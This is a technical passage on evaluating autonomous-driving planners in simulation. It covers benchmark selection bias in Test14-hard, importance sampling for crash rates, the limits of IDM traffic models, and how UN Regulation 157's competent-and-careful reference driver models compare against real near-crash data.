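Suppose two planners each fail 100 of 1,000 scenarios, and 50 of those scenarios are the same for both. If someone builds a "hard" test from the 100 scenarios that the first planner failed, the first planner scores zero and the second passes half. Building the test from the second planner's failures would reverse the result, although both planners fail equally often across the full set.

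Test14-hard consists of the scenarios where PDM-Closed did worst, which biases comparisons against it. With log replay, PDM-Closed leads Diffusion Planner by about three points on Val14 but trails it by 11 on Test14-hard. Selection alone could produce a reversal like this, so the comparison can't show whether Diffusion Planner is also better in hard scenes. Planners built on PDM-Closed, such as PDM-Hybrid, share many of its failures, so they share part of the disadvantage.

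A fairer selection uses features of the scene, such as crossing paths or dense traffic, or the failures of a planner that isn't in the comparison. Researchers can also choose dangerous scenes deliberately and then correct for having done so. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, do this with importance sampling, which makes rare events common in the simulation and gives each one less weight in the result:

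crash rate ≈ (1/n) Σ W(xᵢ) × P(crash | xᵢ), with W(x) = P(x)/q(x)

Here n is the number of runs, P(x) is the probability of run x in normal traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the simulator. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in one of every 10,000 encounters on the road, and the simulator raises that to one in ten. Each crash after such a cut-in then counts as a thousandth of a crash. If 1,000 simulated encounters produce 20 of these crashes, the estimated rate is 20 × 0.001/1,000, or 2 per 100,000 encounters. Results on Test14-hard can't be corrected this way because nobody knows how often its scenes would occur in normal driving.

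### What a simulated crash means

Even with fair tuning and enough runs, the traffic model limits what a crash rate can show. Tian and colleagues observe that researchers judge driving safety mainly by how often collisions occur. In 2008, Kesting and colleagues rejected simulated collisions as evidence about safety, because modellers program the simulated drivers to avoid them. They argued that a safety study would have to simulate human perception and reaction "with all its weak points", and they knew of no general way to do that.

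In the classification that Liu and colleagues use, 41% of crashes come from recognition errors, such as failing to notice another car, 33% from bad decisions, 11% from poor execution and 7% from sleep. An IDM driver makes none of these errors. When it crashes, the cause is usually something else, such as a cap on braking, a long time step or a car it ignored because that car was in another lane. A planner that crashes less often in IDM traffic may simply be better at avoiding these situations.

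Simulated crashes can expose a planner's faults. For example, pulling out in front of a car that has no room to stop is a bad decision whatever formula controls that car. But a simulation can estimate how often a planner would crash on the road only if the simulated traffic creates dangerous situations about as often as real traffic does.

Fitting the traffic model to ordinary driving doesn't solve this. Kesting and Treiber added a reaction delay to their fitted IDM drivers and found that delays well below the time gap had almost no effect on the error, while longer ones caused collisions. Recordings of normal following therefore provide little evidence about reaction times, which can decide whether an emergency ends in a crash. *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions* (2025) combines road recordings with driving-simulator experiments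 because the recordings did not measure distraction. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) describes how a model can stay close to a recorded path on average and still predict a collision that the human driver avoided.

### Near misses and simulated mistakes

One way to reduce the number of runs needed is to count near misses as well as crashes, because near misses are more common. The usual measures are time to collision and post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a shared space and another entering it. With 200 runs each, the difference between near-miss rates of 40% and 30% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it is just large enough to detect.

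This helps with sample size, but the number of near misses also depends on the traffic model. *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes* (2020) simulated attentive and inattentive drivers and counted 3 crashes and 38 near crashes, about 13 near crashes per crash. A field study had recorded 82 crashes and 761 near crashes, a ratio of about 9. The ratios are similar, but the paper cautions against direct comparison because the simulated drivers' aggressiveness and the threshold for a near crash were modelling choices. Three crashes are also too few to give a reliable ratio.

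A more ambitious response makes the simulated drivers err as people do. Liu and colleagues give each simulated driver a small probability, at every time step, of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. Missed red lights, dangerous cut-ins and roundabout conflicts then arise without anyone scripting them. The researchers compare the simulated mix of crash types with real crash statistics, adjust the probability of each error by a factor of between 0.5 and 2, and rerun the simulation until the two agree.

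The resulting traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to Michigan's 3.00. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had fitted the errors to crash statistics. The simulation also used the roads of a test track with three roundabouts, whereas the 3.00 covers the whole state. Predicting crash rates in another town without refitting the model would be much better evidence.

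Even so, the method can support conclusions about large differences in safety. The second part of the study estimates that Autoware crashes 3.01 times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Even if errors in the traffic model inflated that estimate tenfold, Autoware would still crash about 100 times as often as a human driver. A much smaller error could invalidate a claim that one planner crashes 20% less often than another. The tests also found that Autoware could stop unexpectedly at certain roundabouts. Its developers fixed the fault, which was useful whether or not the estimated crash rate was right.

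Other researchers compare the events leading up to a crash as well as the number of crashes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) reports that its simulated crashes are closer to real ones than those of competing methods, including in how quickly drivers react and how hard they brake. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) fits a driver model by hand to two kinds of emergency, then tests it with the same settings on a third, in which another car turns right into the driver's path. This is a stricter check than matching statistics used in the fit.

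### Reference drivers in safety approval

Regulators also need a human standard, but they have used driver models other than IDM. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, covers automated lane-keeping systems, which take over driving on motorways. It includes two models of a "competent and careful" driver, which help authorities decide whether a human could have prevented a particular crash. If so, the automated system must prevent it too. The models cover cut-ins, sudden braking by the car ahead, and cars that leave the lane and reveal something slower ahead.

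In a cut-in, model 1 treats the other car as a danger once that car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. After 1.15 seconds, the model brakes if the time to collision is below 2 seconds, and its deceleration reaches 7.6 m/s² after another 0.6 seconds. Model 2 predicts whether the two cars' paths will meet and brakes in proportion to the risk, at up to 6 m/s², after a delay of 0.75 seconds.

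Both models include a reaction time, the other car's sideways movement and a realistic limit on braking, all of which IDM lacks. They can therefore estimate whether an attentive person could have avoided a given crash. But they only brake, and only when they detect danger, so they can't serve as a baseline planner for a whole drive.

The two models can give different results. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s, and a car 24 m ahead in the next lane is travelling at 15 m/s. That car moves sideways at 1 m/s and has to cover 1.6 m to enter the ego vehicle's path.

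- Model 1 starts to brake after about 1.5 seconds, when the gap is under 9 m, and hits the car at a closing speed of about 3 m/s.
- Model 2 starts after 0.75 seconds and avoids it by at least 2 m.
- IDM, with braking capped at 7.6 m/s², does nothing until the car is in its path at 1.6 seconds. It then brakes at full strength at once and avoids the car by 1.4 m.

This crash would count as unpreventable under model 1 and preventable under model 2. IDM avoids it despite starting last, because it has no reaction time and its brakes act instantly. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) similarly finds that the effect of testers' scenario descriptions depends on the driver model and the pass criterion.

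Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 real cut-ins that nearly ended in a crash. The events came from a project that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 American volunteers. The researchers removed each driver's braking and held the car's speed constant until the model started braking, after which the model controlled the car. With no braking at all, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

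Model 1 braked in 34 of the events, a median of 0.5 seconds later than the human, and crashed in three. In all three, the other car was moving sideways quickly. Model 1 reacts to position after a fixed delay, so it can't respond faster when the situation is more urgent. Model 2 never crashed and braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier than the human. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds earlier, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away.

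The human drivers had avoided every crash partly because the sample contained only near-crashes. Test14-hard has the same selection problem, but the effect here is probably small, since only 3 of the 685 events in the original search were crashes. The small number of events is a bigger limitation, because three crashes out of a possible 24 are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from 3 to 32%. The difference in braking times is better established. Olleja and colleagues argue that these drivers were probably no more careful than average, so a "competent and careful" driver should react at least as early as these drivers did. Model 1 usually reacted later. A standard based on model 1 could therefore approve a car that crashes where ordinary people don't, and one based on model 2 could be too strict for any person to meet.

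Beating these reference drivers in simulation does not prove skill either. Alms, Couéraud and Wagner (2024), in *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO*, ran SUMO's adaptive cruise control model through the regulation's cut-in test. At low speeds it crashed in 3.3% of cases, compared with 5.6% for model 2 and 25.5% for model 1. They attribute the low rate to SUMO's lack of a proper reaction time and to the simulated car receiving information about the lane change as soon as it begins. No real car has that information, so the low crash rate is weak evidence of how well the model drives.

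In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and any simulation tools used as evidence must meet strict credibility criteria. A proposed amendment to the guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, whether through a reference driver model, data on real drivers or another method. This avoids making one flawed formula the legal standard, but it makes manufacturers' safety claims harder to compare.
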